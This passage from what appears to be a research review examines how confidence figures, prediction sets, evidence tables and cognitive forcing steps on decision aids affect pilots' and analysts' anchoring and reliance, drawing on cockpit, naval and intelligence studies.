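Many pilots said they would rather see the probabilities and make the decision themselves. Taylor and Reising report that aircrew at a 1994 workshop accepted the idea of an electronic crewmember as long as it caused no surprises and they remained in charge. They also wanted information related to their own criteria for a decision, which a percentage alone may not provide. For example, a pilot might want to know whether the contact answered the transponder query, and "hostile, 70 percent" doesn't include that.

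A compromise would be to show the confidence only when the pilot asks for it. In a simulated flight task from 1986, however, the effort of requesting advice from an expert system reduced overall mission performance. When the advice appeared automatically, performance was better than with no advice. The pilots in that study were requesting the advice itself, but requesting the system's confidence would also take effort.

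### Selcon's near ties

In 1990, Stephen Selcon tested whether showing people the probabilities of different options helped them decide. According to Endsley and Kiris, the probabilities made people faster and more confident only when they were clearly different. When the probabilities were similar, people took longer than they did when shown none.

A contact rated 97 percent hostile will often look hostile on other evidence too, so the pilot needs little help with it. The pilot needs more help with a contact rated 52 percent hostile and 48 percent friendly, but showing the probabilities slows that decision, while it speeds up decisions about clear contacts. The average effect on speed therefore depends on the mix of contacts. If the probabilities save two seconds on each clear contact and add four seconds on each near tie, the display saves time overall only when fewer than a third of the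 contacts are near ties. A trial that used mostly clear contacts would make the display look faster than it would be in a confused battle.

The slowing may still be right. Suppose the pilot can consult an independent source that is right 80 percent of the time for friends and enemies alike, and that both kinds of error are equally bad. For the contact at 52 percent, following the other source instead of the classifier raises the chance of a right answer from 52 to 80 percent. For a contact at 95 percent, the odds are 19 to 1 that it is hostile. A contradictory report from the other source would divide those odds by 4, to nearly 5 to 1. The pilot would make the same decision either way, so checking would waste time. In this example, checking can change the decision only when the classifier's confidence is below 80 percent.

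A display that speeds up clear decisions and slows close ones therefore gives pilots more time for the contacts worth checking. The extra time guards against anchoring only if pilots use it to look for new evidence, because comparing a confidence score of 52 with one of 48 delays the decision without telling them anything new. Selcon's finding concerns decision speed and how confident pilots felt, so it doesn't settle whether the slower decisions were better.

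### Percentages, words, bars and ranks

Endsley and Kiris tested whether the format of the confidence information matters. They recruited 45 Air Force pilots, who averaged about 2,100 flight hours, and 45 students who had never flown. Three-quarters of the pilots had trained in tactical aircraft, and a third reported combat experience.

Each participant saw ten still pictures of a cockpit display and chose one of three actions for each, such as attacking one target or attacking all of them. The simulated aid rated the three actions using information from ten experienced fighter pilots. Separate groups saw the aid's confidence in each action as a percentage, a word (high, medium or low), a bar or a rank. A control group saw the actions without confidence information. Participants then solved six written driving problems, such as choosing a route with limited fuel, with confidence information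 in the same format.

The table gives the mean decision times across both tasks and both kinds of participant. It also shows how each format would present a clear case and a near tie. The probabilities are made up for illustration, and the words are based on assumed cutoffs at one-third and two-thirds.

| Format | Options at 90, 7 and 3 percent | Options at 46, 42 and 12 percent | Mean decision time |
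|---|---|---|---|
| Words | High, low, low | Medium, medium, low | 10.0 s |
| Ranks | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 12.3 s |
| No confidence shown | – | – | 12.9 s |
| Bars | One long, two very short | Two of similar length, one short | 14.0 s |
| Percentages | 90%, 7%, 3% | 46%, 42%, 12% | 14.7 s |

Pilots were significantly faster with words than with any other format. Ranks made little difference to speed, and they make a near tie look the same as a clear case. Words preserve that distinction but don't show which of two close options is ahead. Leaving out the order could save time, because the pilot has no small difference to weigh, or it could leave the pilot without a leading option to follow. The overall averages don't show which happened because they combine clear and close cases.

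The advantage of words is less certain for pilots in air combat than the table suggests. Compared with no confidence information, words significantly sped up decisions by the students and decisions on the driving problems, but not decisions by the pilots or decisions on the air-combat pictures. Percentages and bars significantly slowed decisions on the air-combat pictures. Pilots using words on those pictures did have the lowest average decision time of any group, at 8.7 seconds. Endsley and Kiris conclude that the detail in percentages and bars slowed the novices considerably but was less of a problem for the experts.

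The statistical analysis also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. It treats 1,425 responses as independent, but they came from 90 people, each of whom used only one format. Each format had 18 users, nine of them pilots, so a few slow people in the percentage group could account for part of its longer average time.

None of the formats significantly changed which actions people chose or how confident they felt in their choices. In the air-combat pictures, the pilots chose something other than the best action 23 percent of the time and the students 42 percent. In the driving problems, the rates were 4.6 and 8.8 percent. The students had no tactical knowledge, yet they chose the aid's top option no more often when the display showed them which one it was. Endsley and Kiris suggest that the students may have been guessing, but random guesses among three actions would miss the best one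 67 percent of the time, so they must have got some information from the pictures themselves.

Endsley and Kiris recommend expressing confidence in words when speed is important, but they doubt whether systems should display probabilities at all, since doing so improved nobody's decisions. A more basic limitation for anchoring is that the scoring treated the aid's top option as the best one, so the experiment could not show whether low confidence helps a pilot reject a wrong recommendation.

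### Confidence that changes during the flight

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, studied pilots using a neural-network aid that helped them detect and respond to ice on the aircraft. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion-base simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its current confidence, updated continuously.

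McGuirl and Sarter point out that a pilot cannot tell from an overall figure when to follow the aid. Pilots who saw the updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They also estimated the aid's accuracy better and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it did not work.

The reversals bear most directly on anchoring, because these pilots had committed to one diagnosis and then gave it up. A low figure at the start may have led them to treat the diagnosis as provisional, or a falling figure may have prompted them to reconsider it. If the first explanation is right, showing the confidence figure once, with the threat call, might be enough, but if the second is right, the display has to keep updating the figure after the pilot has made a decision, and the pilot has to keep looking at it.

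The icing pilots also had feedback that a fighter pilot may lack. If the aircraft kept handling badly after they responded to the ice, their response was probably wrong. Turning towards a distant contact labelled "hostile" provides no such feedback, and a pilot who has fired may be unable to reverse the decision.

### The cost of "medium"

Something similar to Selcon's effect seems to happen when there is only one option to accept or reject. Montano, McDermid and Cairns, in *Effective Naturalistic Decision Support for Dynamic Reconfiguration Onboard Modern Aircraft*, studied an aid that recommends which electronic functions to switch off after a fault. In one of their experiments, airline pilots first received correct advice marked as fully reliable. In a later flight, all the pilots received wrong advice, which the display marked as low reliability for one group and medium reliability for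 the other. They could accept the advice or switch to a safe mode.

The "medium" group took 42 seconds on average and the "low" group took 33. These averages evidently include the first flight, when both groups saw the same label and averaged 32 seconds overall. If the groups were equally fast on that flight, pilots took about 52 seconds with the medium label and 33 with the low one. With the medium label, pilots also had a higher workload and longer eye fixations, which Montano and colleagues interpret as a sign of difficulty.

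A pilot has reason to discard advice labeled "low" at once and to accept advice labeled "full", but "medium" supports neither choice. A threat display should therefore pair a middle category with something for the pilot to do, such as checking a particular sensor, because the label may otherwise delay the pilot's decision without adding evidence.

Montano and colleagues conclude that the low label helped pilots discard wrong advice, though they had too few participants for firm conclusions about accuracy. In real use, some low-confidence advice is right, but the experiment did not test whether pilots would reject correct advice because it had a low label. Every piece of advice marked "low" or "medium" was wrong, so a pilot who rejected everything with a low label would have had a perfect score.

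A more recent experiment included both cases. People received advice that the automation was either "somewhat" or "highly" confident in. With the lower confidence, they rejected more of the wrong advice but also accepted less of the right advice. They also took longer and reported a higher workload. They were no more accurate overall than a group that saw no confidence information. The lower confidence seems to have shifted their response bias without improving their sensitivity.

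### Showing the rule behind an alert

A display can also show the rule that triggers an alert instead of a confidence figure. Pritchett and Hansman (1997) studied this in *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands During Closely Spaced Parallel Approaches*, part of a NASA-funded project on collision warnings for aircraft landing side by side. In their first experiment, pilots did not follow about 40 percent of the system's avoidance commands, and in these cases the aircraft more often came too close together. Pilots followed the commands more often when their traffic display showed the least about the other aircraft, perhaps because they had less basis for their own decisions.

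Part of the disagreement seemed to come from different criteria. In a second experiment, without alerts, people tended to react when the other aircraft came within a sideways distance of about 1,350 feet on average, even if it was closing fast. A better rule would also account for its speed, heading and bank.

The third experiment tested whether people would act more like the system if they could see its rule. The 12 participants were three flight instructors, six people with some flying experience and three graduate students with none. They kept a simulated aircraft's wings level while watching a map, and pressed a button when they thought an aircraft on the parallel approach was turning towards them. The map showed the simple distance rule, a more complex rule based on the probability of a collision, or neither. Alerts followed one of these rules or did not appear.

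People's reactions moved towards whichever rule the map showed. Like the weight on advice, this shift can be expressed as the distance their reaction point moved divided by the distance from their usual reaction point to the rule's trigger point. The figures below are for a slowly converging aircraft on a collision course.

| Map display | Sideways distance at which the rule triggered | Average distance at which people reacted | Share of the gap they moved |
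|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | – | 1,240 ft | – |
| Simple distance rule | 1,350 ft | 1,320 ft | 73% |
| Collision-probability rule | 960 ft | 1,210 ft | 11% |

People thus moved most of the way to the simple rule but only slightly towards the complex one, whose boundary changed shape on the map every second. The simple rule was also the worse of the two. It always gave a false alarm when the other aircraft turned towards the participant but would have passed at a safe distance. With slow convergence, the complex rule did so about 46 percent of the time. Displaying a rule can therefore make people anchor on it, and a rule that is easy to read may influence them more than an accurate one.

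When the aircraft was converging quickly on a collision course, fewer people reacted too late if the map showed the complex rule, which was the better one. However, each condition had only 12 runs, and the difference was statistically significant in just one of the three alert conditions. Rates of late reactions and false alarms remained high with every display.

People's reaction times varied most from the timing of the alerts when the alerts followed the complex rule but the map showed the simple one. A fighter's display could have the same kind of mismatch if the label came from all the fused sensor data but the confidence bar beside it described only the radar. The pilot might then see "hostile" next to a nearly empty bar and have no way to tell which to believe.

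On a threat display, the threshold for declaring a contact hostile would correspond to the map's boundary. A mark showing how far the evidence exceeds this threshold would let the pilot see which decisions are marginal. Half of the participants in the Pritchett and Hansman experiment said they used the alerts as an additional consideration in such decisions.

### Fighter pilots classifying targets

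In one experiment, fighter pilots classified objects, a task close to the one this report covers, using three versions of a display. The first gave only text information about the object, and the second added the class that an automatic aid suggested. The third also graphically showed the sensor values that the aid had used, alongside uncertain values from past observations.

The pilots made the most correct classifications with the third version and trusted it most. They took longer with the second and third versions than with the text alone, and reported a slightly higher workload with the third. Their confidence in their own decisions did not differ between the versions, but they generally believed that, after longer training, the aid would help them make better and more confident decisions faster.

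These results are encouraging for accuracy but not for speed. A bare suggestion gives the pilot a second opinion to reconcile with their own, which takes time. Showing the sensor values may let the pilot see why the aid reached its answer and notice a poor match. But the increases in correct answers and trust could also mean that pilots followed a good aid more often. To show that the display reduced anchoring, an experiment would need to report separately how often pilots rejected wrong suggestions and how often they rejected right ones.

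The third version displayed evidence as well as uncertainty, so its advantage may not carry over to a display that adds only a confidence score, such as "70 percent", to the label. The third version does resemble what the aircrew at the 1994 workshop asked for, because sensor values are closer to a pilot's own criteria than a single score is.

Pilots also made better decisions with fuller information in an experiment by Montano and colleagues, and here they decided faster too. The 13 airline pilots chose between two recommendations, one of which was always wrong. They chose correctly 58 percent of the time with a bare description of the fault, 77 percent with a diagram added, and 85 percent when the display also gave explanations, consequences and a reliability figure. Average decision time fell from 37 to 29 seconds. However, every pilot used the three displays in that order, so practice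 could explain some or all of the improvement. The reliability figure was also always "full", so it could not have helped pilots tell the two recommendations apart.

### What still pictures and icing leave out

Endsley and Kiris used still pictures, which presented the evidence and the confidence together and did not change. In flight, a classifier might rate a contact 70 percent hostile at long range and 50 percent a minute later, after a better radar return. An anchored pilot may never take in the second figure. Endsley and Kiris's experiment could not test for this, because participants had no earlier verdict to anchor on. The icing experiment could, because the system updated its confidence figure during the flight.

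Unlike ice, an enemy may imitate something harmless and change its behaviour when the pilot responds. A successful deception can leave the classifier highly confident in the wrong answer, and a pilot who has learned from peaceful flights to trust high confidence would then be more vulnerable.

Participants looking at still pictures also have no aircraft to control. In *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* (Hurault, Jarry and colleagues, 2026), 40 military aircrew checked a simulated drone's statements during a low-level flight in virtual reality. Every 90 seconds, the drone proposed a target and briefly stated the target's position relative to a reference point. Half of the statements were correct, and the aircrew had ten seconds to judge each one from an image.

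Before training, the aircrew took nearly eight seconds per judgment and were wrong about half the time, no better than chance. One group then practised 160 judgments on an ordinary computer in 45 minutes. In a second flight a day later, the trained group was wrong 25 percent of the time and took 6.0 seconds, while the untrained group was wrong 43 percent of the time and took 7.1 seconds. The experiment had no comparison group that did the task on the ground, so it doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from flying.

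The display did not show confidence figures, but the result shows a limit to how much such figures can help. A low figure is useful mainly because it prompts the pilot to check, and a check that is right only half the time adds no information. If these untrained aircrew had seen calibrated figures and relied on their own checks for every proposal rated below 80 percent, their accuracy on proposals rated 70 percent would have fallen from 70 to 50 percent. The trained group, whose accuracy was 75 percent, would have improved slightly on the drone's accuracy for those proposals, provided that their errors were independent of the drone's.

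Bunting, Selcon and colleagues (1997), in *Validation of the Explanatory Concept for Decision Support in Air-to-Air Combat*, had military pilots fight one another in simulated combat beyond visual range. One display showed the zones in which each side's missiles were likely to succeed, another showed only the enemy's zones, and a third showed neither. The study found better attacking performance with the decision aid. Hesitating can put a pilot at a disadvantage in such a trial, unlike in a test with still pictures, because the opponent keeps manoeuvring while the pilot thinks. However, the zones did not show how sure the software was of a contact's identity. To test a confidence display in the same way, experimenters would have to add friendly aircraft and some wrong threat calls to the fight.

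## Experiments that show several hypotheses in place of one verdict

A pilot who sees a low confidence figure beside "hostile" can tell that the call may be wrong, but still has to think of what else the contact could be. A competing-hypotheses display shows the alternatives as a ranked list, a prediction set or a table of evidence. Researchers have tested these designs on very different people and tasks, and have rarely compared them with showing the verdict alone.

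### One contact on three displays

Suppose the classifier rates the earlier contact with the silent transponder 70 percent enemy fighter, 22 percent friendly fighter and 8 percent airliner.

A three-place ranked list shows "enemy fighter, friendly fighter, airliner". Like the ranks that Endsley and Kiris tested, the list would look the same in a much clearer case. A prediction set with the earlier 15 percent cutoff shows "enemy fighter or friendly fighter", but would shrink to "enemy fighter" in the clearer case.

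An evidence table lists the observations and how each hypothesis would account for them.

| Observation | If it is an enemy fighter | If it is a friendly fighter |
|---|---|---|
| No transponder reply | Expected | Its transponder has failed or is off |
| Engine pattern | Expected | Expected |
| Short radar burst | Expected | The receiver misread it, or another aircraft sent it |
| Controller's list of friendly flights | Not yet checked | Not yet checked |

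The list and the set contain only the classifier's conclusions. The table shows the pilot that the engine pattern favours neither side and that one useful check remains. It also takes much longer to read.

### How one suggestion narrows a search

Some of the clearest evidence against showing a single answer comes from flight planning. In 1994, Layton, Smith and McCoy reported an experiment in which airline pilots used a computer tool to reroute a flight around bad weather. One version let them sketch routes, another also found routes that met constraints they set, and a third proposed a route without being asked. Pilots who received an automatic proposal tended to explore fewer alternatives, and some accepted a poor route they might otherwise have rejected.

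Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*, found a similar effect with eight helicopter pilots in a simulator. The pilots had to reach a series of targets by the shortest route that avoided bad weather. A plain display showed the targets and the weather, an advisory display added one recommended route, and a constraint display showed the range of possible routes. The advisory and constraint displays used the same calculation, which tested about 20,000 turning points but could handle only routes with a single turn.

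With each display, the pilots faced 16 situations that the aids were not designed to handle. They found the best solution in 6 of the 16 with the advisory display, and in 14 with either of the other displays. Yet they preferred the advisory display, particularly in those situations. Pilots' preferences are therefore a poor guide to which threat display protects them from a bad call.

The plain display worked as well as the constraint display, so the experiment shows the harm of a single suggestion more clearly than any benefit of showing alternatives. Identification also differs from route planning because a helicopter pilot who ignores the advice can still see the weather and the target on the map, whereas a fighter pilot who ignores a threat call may have little other information.

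### Human trials of prediction sets

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) compared prediction sets with fixed lists of three answers and with no help. They recruited 450 people online, 50 for each combination of task and display. The tasks were to name an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, to pick the emotion expressed in an online comment, and to say what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. The sets and the fixed lists contained the right answer about equally often, and participants knew how often that was. Neither display gave scores or ranked the answers by likelihood.

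People with prediction sets were more accurate than people with fixed lists in all three tasks, and more accurate than people with no help. Prediction sets made people significantly faster only in the task with names, and in the emotion task the people with no help were fastest on average.

The sets were shorter than the fixed lists, averaging between 1.7 and 2.5 answers, and they helped most when they contained just one. Much of the benefit thus came from cases in which the display looked like an ordinary verdict. This is a sensible way to help people with easy cases, but a wrong one-item set could anchor a pilot more firmly than a plain "hostile" would, because the pilot has learned to expect alternatives when the classification is uncertain.

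The trial also had no group that saw only the software's first choice, which is the equivalent of a threat call. In two of the three tasks, that first choice was right more often than the people using prediction sets. In the emotion task, it was right 67 percent of the time and they were right 59 percent of the time, so they would have done better by always copying it. The trial therefore supports variable lists over fixed ones, but it does not show that either is better than a single answer.

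In an image-labelling experiment published in 2024, Zhang, Hullman and colleagues compared prediction sets with a single label and a fixed list. On easy images, people were no more accurate with the sets than with either alternative, and sometimes less accurate. The sets, especially short ones, helped with images unlike those the classifier had learned from. A pilot most needs help with unfamiliar contacts, but the guarantee that a set will contain the true identity doesn't extend to them.

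People mostly choose from the set they are given. Cresswell and colleagues' participants did so in 92 to 99 percent of trials, close to the rate at which the sets contained the right answer. This match doesn't show that people left the set when it lacked the right answer. Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez found in a study with 2,751 participants that people did better when they had to choose from the set than when they could pick any answer. A display that blocked other answers would still be dangerous in a fighter, because an enemy may fly something that the classifier has never seen.

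### When a longer list misleads

Each added hypothesis takes time to read and consider, which is one objection to showing more of them. Cresswell and colleagues gave a further 50 people sets for the emotion task that averaged 2.8 answers instead of 2.5. Accuracy fell from 59.1 to 56.9 percent, though a gap that small could easily be chance. People did about equally well on sets of the same length under both settings, but the longer setting produced fewer sets with a single answer.

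Another objection is that an unlikely identity seems more likely just because it appears on the screen. When 62 Dutch military analysts and cadets judged the probabilities of two rival hypotheses, about two-thirds gave figures that added up to more than 100 percent on average. On a threat display, such overestimates could make the side with more entries seem more likely. Suppose a contact is 60 percent likely to be a friendly fighter and 20 percent likely to be each of two enemy types. A pilot who gives the three names equal weight will put the chance of an enemy at 67 percent, when it is 40.

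Designers can address both objections by grouping identities that call for the same response. A pilot deciding whether to fire needs to know that the contact may be friendly, but the difference between two enemy types can often wait. The display would then show "friendly fighter or enemy fighter" instead of the three names. Adding probabilities would correct the impression that the entries are equally likely, although near-equal figures slow people down. If the set also shrinks to one entry for clear contacts, only doubtful contacts require extra reading.

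A short list can also be dangerous because of what it leaves out. In the opening example, the 15 percent cutoff removes "airliner" from the set because its probability is only 8 percent. The cutoff ignores the consequences of a mistake, and shooting down an airliner may be the worst one possible. A pilot might reasonably want to see that possibility even when it is unlikely. Designers could use a lower cutoff for civilian aircraft, though this would make lists longer near busy air routes.

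### The *Vincennes* and an anchor without a machine verdict

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf only about seven minutes after the airliner took off, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew believed the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter coming to attack.

The Navy's inquiry examined recordings from Aegis, the ship's combat system, which showed an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. Members of the crew had reported a descending F-14. The inquiry concluded that stress and expectation had probably led people to distort the data to fit a scenario they already believed. Kahn and colleagues describe the crew as rejecting a correct civilian identification. That description needs qualifying, because the system supplied correct data about the aircraft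 and the crew misidentified it.

A later explanation for part of the error is that the system had changed the airliner's track number, the label the crew used for it, and given the old number to a different aircraft that was descending. Some of the crew may have read correct figures for the wrong aircraft. If so, the problem was partly the display's design, and thinking more carefully about the hypotheses would not have solved it.

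Even the correct altitude would not have shown whether the aircraft was a threat. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) explains that ships' crews generally regard aircraft above 20,000 feet as harmless and those below 10,000 as more suspicious, but many harmless and hostile aircraft fly in between. The airliner was at roughly 12,000 feet when the ship fired. A crew would normally weigh about a dozen such clues, and two or three alone rarely give a definite answer.

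The case matters for threat displays because the usual remedies address the influence of a machine's verdict. Marking a label "70 percent" does little for a crew whose expectation of an attack didn't come from the label. A display that places "climbing" and "civilian code" beside "airliner" at least shows the contrary evidence together with what it means, though people under fire might not read it.

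### What the Navy's display changed

The Navy began the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme in response to the *Vincennes* shootdown and to the opposite error a year earlier. In 1987, the captain of the frigate *Stark* had judged an approaching Iraqi jet to be no threat, and the jet hit the ship with two missiles.

*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that experienced officers made similar mistakes in the programme's early simulations. Some kept their first threat assessment throughout a scenario regardless of new information. Others confused track numbers, or remembered a contact as descending when it was climbing. The team responded with a display with several panels, including a contact's height and distance over time, a schedule of possible responses, and a list of the most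 urgent contacts.

The evidence table, a panel called "basis for assessment", listed the evidence for and against an assessment of "threat" or "non-threat" and the assumptions behind it (Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*). To accept "threat", for example, the captain might have to assume that the aircraft carried a weapon. Seeing that assumption could prompt the captain to send a friendly aircraft to look.

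Eight expert teams tested the display in a simulated combat centre. The study focused on the captain and the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's fighting. Each team played two scenarios with only its usual equipment and two with the display added. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions near a coast, in which many ambiguous contacts arrived in a short time.

At set points, the experimenters asked the teams which contacts mattered most and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. With the display, the teams picked out significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through the scenarios. By the end, they did equally well without it, perhaps because the threats had become obvious. Teams were also more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats when using the display. The numbers of warnings they issued and contacts they illuminated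 with radar did not change.

This is encouraging evidence about expert crews under pressure, but Morrison and colleagues did not report how often the teams mistook a harmless aircraft for an enemy, or how many seconds they took to decide. More timely defence would have helped the *Stark*, but the test did not measure whether crews became slower to believe they were under attack, which is what the *Vincennes* needed.

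The evidence table's contribution is also unknown, because the team lacked the resources to test the panels separately. The officers looked most often at the panels in the upper half of the display, and the table was in the lower half. They rated it as a substantial help when the data conflicted and they had time to read it. An earlier analysis of officers' work suggests that this would not happen often. Officers matched events to a familiar pattern in 87 percent of their exchanges about what was happening, and constructed a new explanation in only 12 percent.

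In a later Navy study, *Air Threat Assessment*, Liebhaber and Feher report that experienced air-defence staff first decided what kind of aircraft a contact probably was, then checked a handful of clues against that expectation. When a clue did not fit, they showed no sign of switching to another type of aircraft. In about 36 percent of such cases, they explained the mismatch, for example by suggesting another cause for the reading or a plausible intention on the pilot's part. They did adjust their threat rating for the aircraft, so they had not ignored the contrary evidence.

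These findings point to a weakness in any table of evidence. An officer can accept the entry "climbing" as true and still explain it as a fighter gaining height before an attack. The table has to show that "airliner" explains the same fact with fewer assumptions. The Navy's panel was meant to do this by listing the assumptions, but Liebhaber and Feher note that its approach to threat assessment had received little investigation. They also report that sailors who used the threat-ranking software found it too simple.

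### Testing Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have used a written version of the evidence table for decades. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, devised Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and trust evidence that supports what one already believes. Analysts draw a table with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side. They mark each item as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis and favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

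The rule can go wrong because it ignores base rates. Suppose the ambiguous contact is either an enemy or a friendly fighter, and friendly fighters in the area outnumber enemy ones 50 to 1. One friendly fighter in 20 fails to answer a transponder query, while an enemy never answers. An enemy is twice as likely as a friendly fighter to emit the radar burst. An analyst following the rule would count two items against "friendly" and none against "enemy", and choose "enemy". If the two clues are independent, the odds that the contact is an enemy are 1/50 × 20 × 2 = 0.8, or a probability of 44 percent.

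Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested the technique on 50 British intelligence analysts. They randomly assigned half to a half-day training session in the technique and told them to use it. All 50 then had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using each tribe's share of the population and 12 items of evidence, such as the language he spoke. By Bayes' rule, the most likely tribe had a probability of 46 percent.

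The training made almost no difference to accuracy. Among the trained analysts, 36 percent chose the best answer, compared with 33 percent of the untrained analysts and the 25 percent expected from guessing. The trained analysts paid more attention to how well each item separated the hypotheses. But only 3 of the 25 trained analysts used the tribes' population shares, compared with 13 of the 25 untrained analysts. Nine of the trained analysts also reached a conclusion that did not match their own tables.

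Only 5 of the 25 trained analysts applied the technique as Heuer intended, judging the hypotheses solely by the evidence against them. Most counted evidence on both sides, as the untrained analysts did, which is arguably the better method because it uses all the information. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what happens when an organisation teaches the technique than of what the technique would do if people followed it exactly.

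*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) examined the probabilities the same analysts gave. The trained analysts broke the rules of probability more often and were slightly less accurate. Karvetski and Mandel later gave 227 people six cases with evidence of varying reliability, and the technique again did not make their probabilities more coherent.

In these experiments, people could see all the evidence for a case before they answered, so they had no early verdict to give up. A 2008 study by Lehner and colleagues came closer to the pilot's problem, because its 24 participants received evidence in stages and the early items favoured one hypothesis. The technique reduced confirmation bias only in people with no experience of analysis; those with experience were less biased to begin with. It did not seem to make either group more willing to switch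 hypotheses. In 2019, Whitesmith found that the technique reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which evidence arrived.

The layout of the table may matter too. In one experiment, 161 staff and students at a British university compared two hypotheses. One had more supporting evidence, but the other looked better to anyone who also considered the evidence against each. Most people chose the first when the hypotheses ran across the top of the table, as Heuer recommended, or when they read the evidence as text. Most chose the second when each hypothesis had its own row, perhaps because they could read everything about one hypothesis before moving to the next. A designer could give each hypothesis its own row on a cockpit display without using more space.

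Other displays have had some success with military staff. Hutchins and colleagues cite a 1988 study in which Army intelligence analysts showed less confirmation bias when the display showed how uncertain the locations of enemy units were. Dhami and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which graphical displays reduced naval personnel's attention to confirming evidence. In both cases, staff only had to read the display, whereas analysts using Heuer's technique had to fill in the table themselves. A pilot would have no time to do that, but software could complete the table, and the failures of the written technique do not rule out that approach.

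### Evidence without a recommendation

In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a further step, "evaluative AI", in his paper *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* The person chooses a hypothesis, and the software sets out the evidence for and against it. The software can help narrow the options but need not recommend one. Most decision aids recommend an answer and then explain it. Miller argued that this leaves people with little to do except accept or reject the answer, and that the explanation only supports what the machine has already chosen.

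The Navy's panel started from the system's assessment of "threat" or "non-threat". With evaluative AI, the pilot might select "friendly fighter" first and see that the engine pattern fits, that only a fault would explain the missing reply, and that nobody has asked the controller. The pilot could then check "enemy fighter" the same way, and the system would not need to label the aircraft "hostile".

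Le, Miller and colleagues tested this idea in 2024 with a task in which people judged the price range of houses. They measured each item's contribution by its weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = ln[P(evidence if the hypothesis is true) / P(evidence if it is false)]

Each item's weight is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, so the weights of independent items add up. In the example with 50 friendly fighters for each enemy, the missing reply has a weight of ln 20, or 3.0, in favour of "enemy", the radar burst has 0.7 and the engine pattern has 0. A display could draw these weights as bars, but a pilot who saw only those bars would think the case for "enemy" overwhelming. The base rate contributes ln(1/50), or −3.9, which slightly outweighs the other three combined, so it needs its own bar.

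People who saw the evidence for and against each hypothesis made more accurate decisions than people who received a recommendation, and relied less on the AI when it was wrong. They also did better than people who saw an explanation without a recommendation. However, they rejected correct AI judgments slightly more often than the recommendation group. This result supports Miller's argument more directly than the trials of prediction sets do, because one comparison group received an ordinary recommendation. But judging house prices is a calm task, and a pilot who has to open and compare several hypotheses may run out of time.

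The approach also relies on the pilot to ask about the right hypothesis. Members of the *Vincennes* crew who expected an F-14 might have opened "F-14", found several items supporting it and never opened "airliner". Software could reduce this risk by showing the best-supported rival beside whatever the pilot selects, along with the item that best distinguishes them. For the contact with the silent transponder, it would show "friendly fighter" next to "enemy fighter" and suggest a call to the controller.

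## Experiments that make people judge before they accept

The displays described so far mostly change what a pilot sees, and a pilot in a hurry can ignore much of it. Cognitive forcing is harder to ignore because the display doesn't advance until the pilot completes a step.

The idea comes from medicine, where the emergency physician Pat Croskerry described "cognitive forcing strategies" in 2003 to counter diagnostic errors. Many of these errors result from bias or from putting information together badly rather than from a lack of knowledge. The strategies might require a doctor to work through a checklist, pause before settling on a diagnosis, or rule out an alternative. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice. They cite studies in which such steps improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias did.

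Some of the medical evidence is unfavourable. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, ran a randomised trial in which doctors solved written cases designed to induce bias. The forcing tool did not reduce their errors, although doctors who used it in interviews thought it helped.

### Forcing steps in a cockpit

| What the user has to do | What it could be in a cockpit |
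|---|---|
| Answer before seeing the advice | The pilot designates the contact as hostile, friendly or unknown, and only then does the classifier's label appear |
| Ask for the advice | The label stays hidden until the pilot presses a switch |
| Wait for the advice | The label appears after a fixed delay, while the sensor data are already on the screen |
| Complete a partial explanation | The display shows "no transponder reply" and "shared engine type" and leaves the pilot to work out what they imply |
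| Give a reason before accepting | The pilot selects the piece of evidence that best supports "hostile" before confirming it |

Answering first best protects the pilot's independence, but only if nothing else reveals the label, such as a red symbol that another aircraft sends over the data link. Asking for advice takes effort, which reduced mission performance in the 1986 flight task. Waiting requires no input, but the pilot may spend the delay on something other than the contact.

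### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested three of these steps on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. They chose both ingredients from lists of about ten. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75 percent of the meals. In the rest, it suggested replacing a different one.

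Some participants had no AI. Others saw its suggestion and an explanation at once, and some of them also saw a confidence percentage when the AI was unsure. In the forcing designs, people had to click to see the suggestion, answer before seeing it and then revise, or wait 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
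|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Removed the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the ingredient the AI wrongly suggested | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made the best choice both times, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Made the best choice both times when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on the AI from 64 to 48 percent when people chose what to remove. For the complete answer, over-reliance fell only from 30 to 26 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Even with forcing, people given a wrong suggestion did much worse than those who had no AI.

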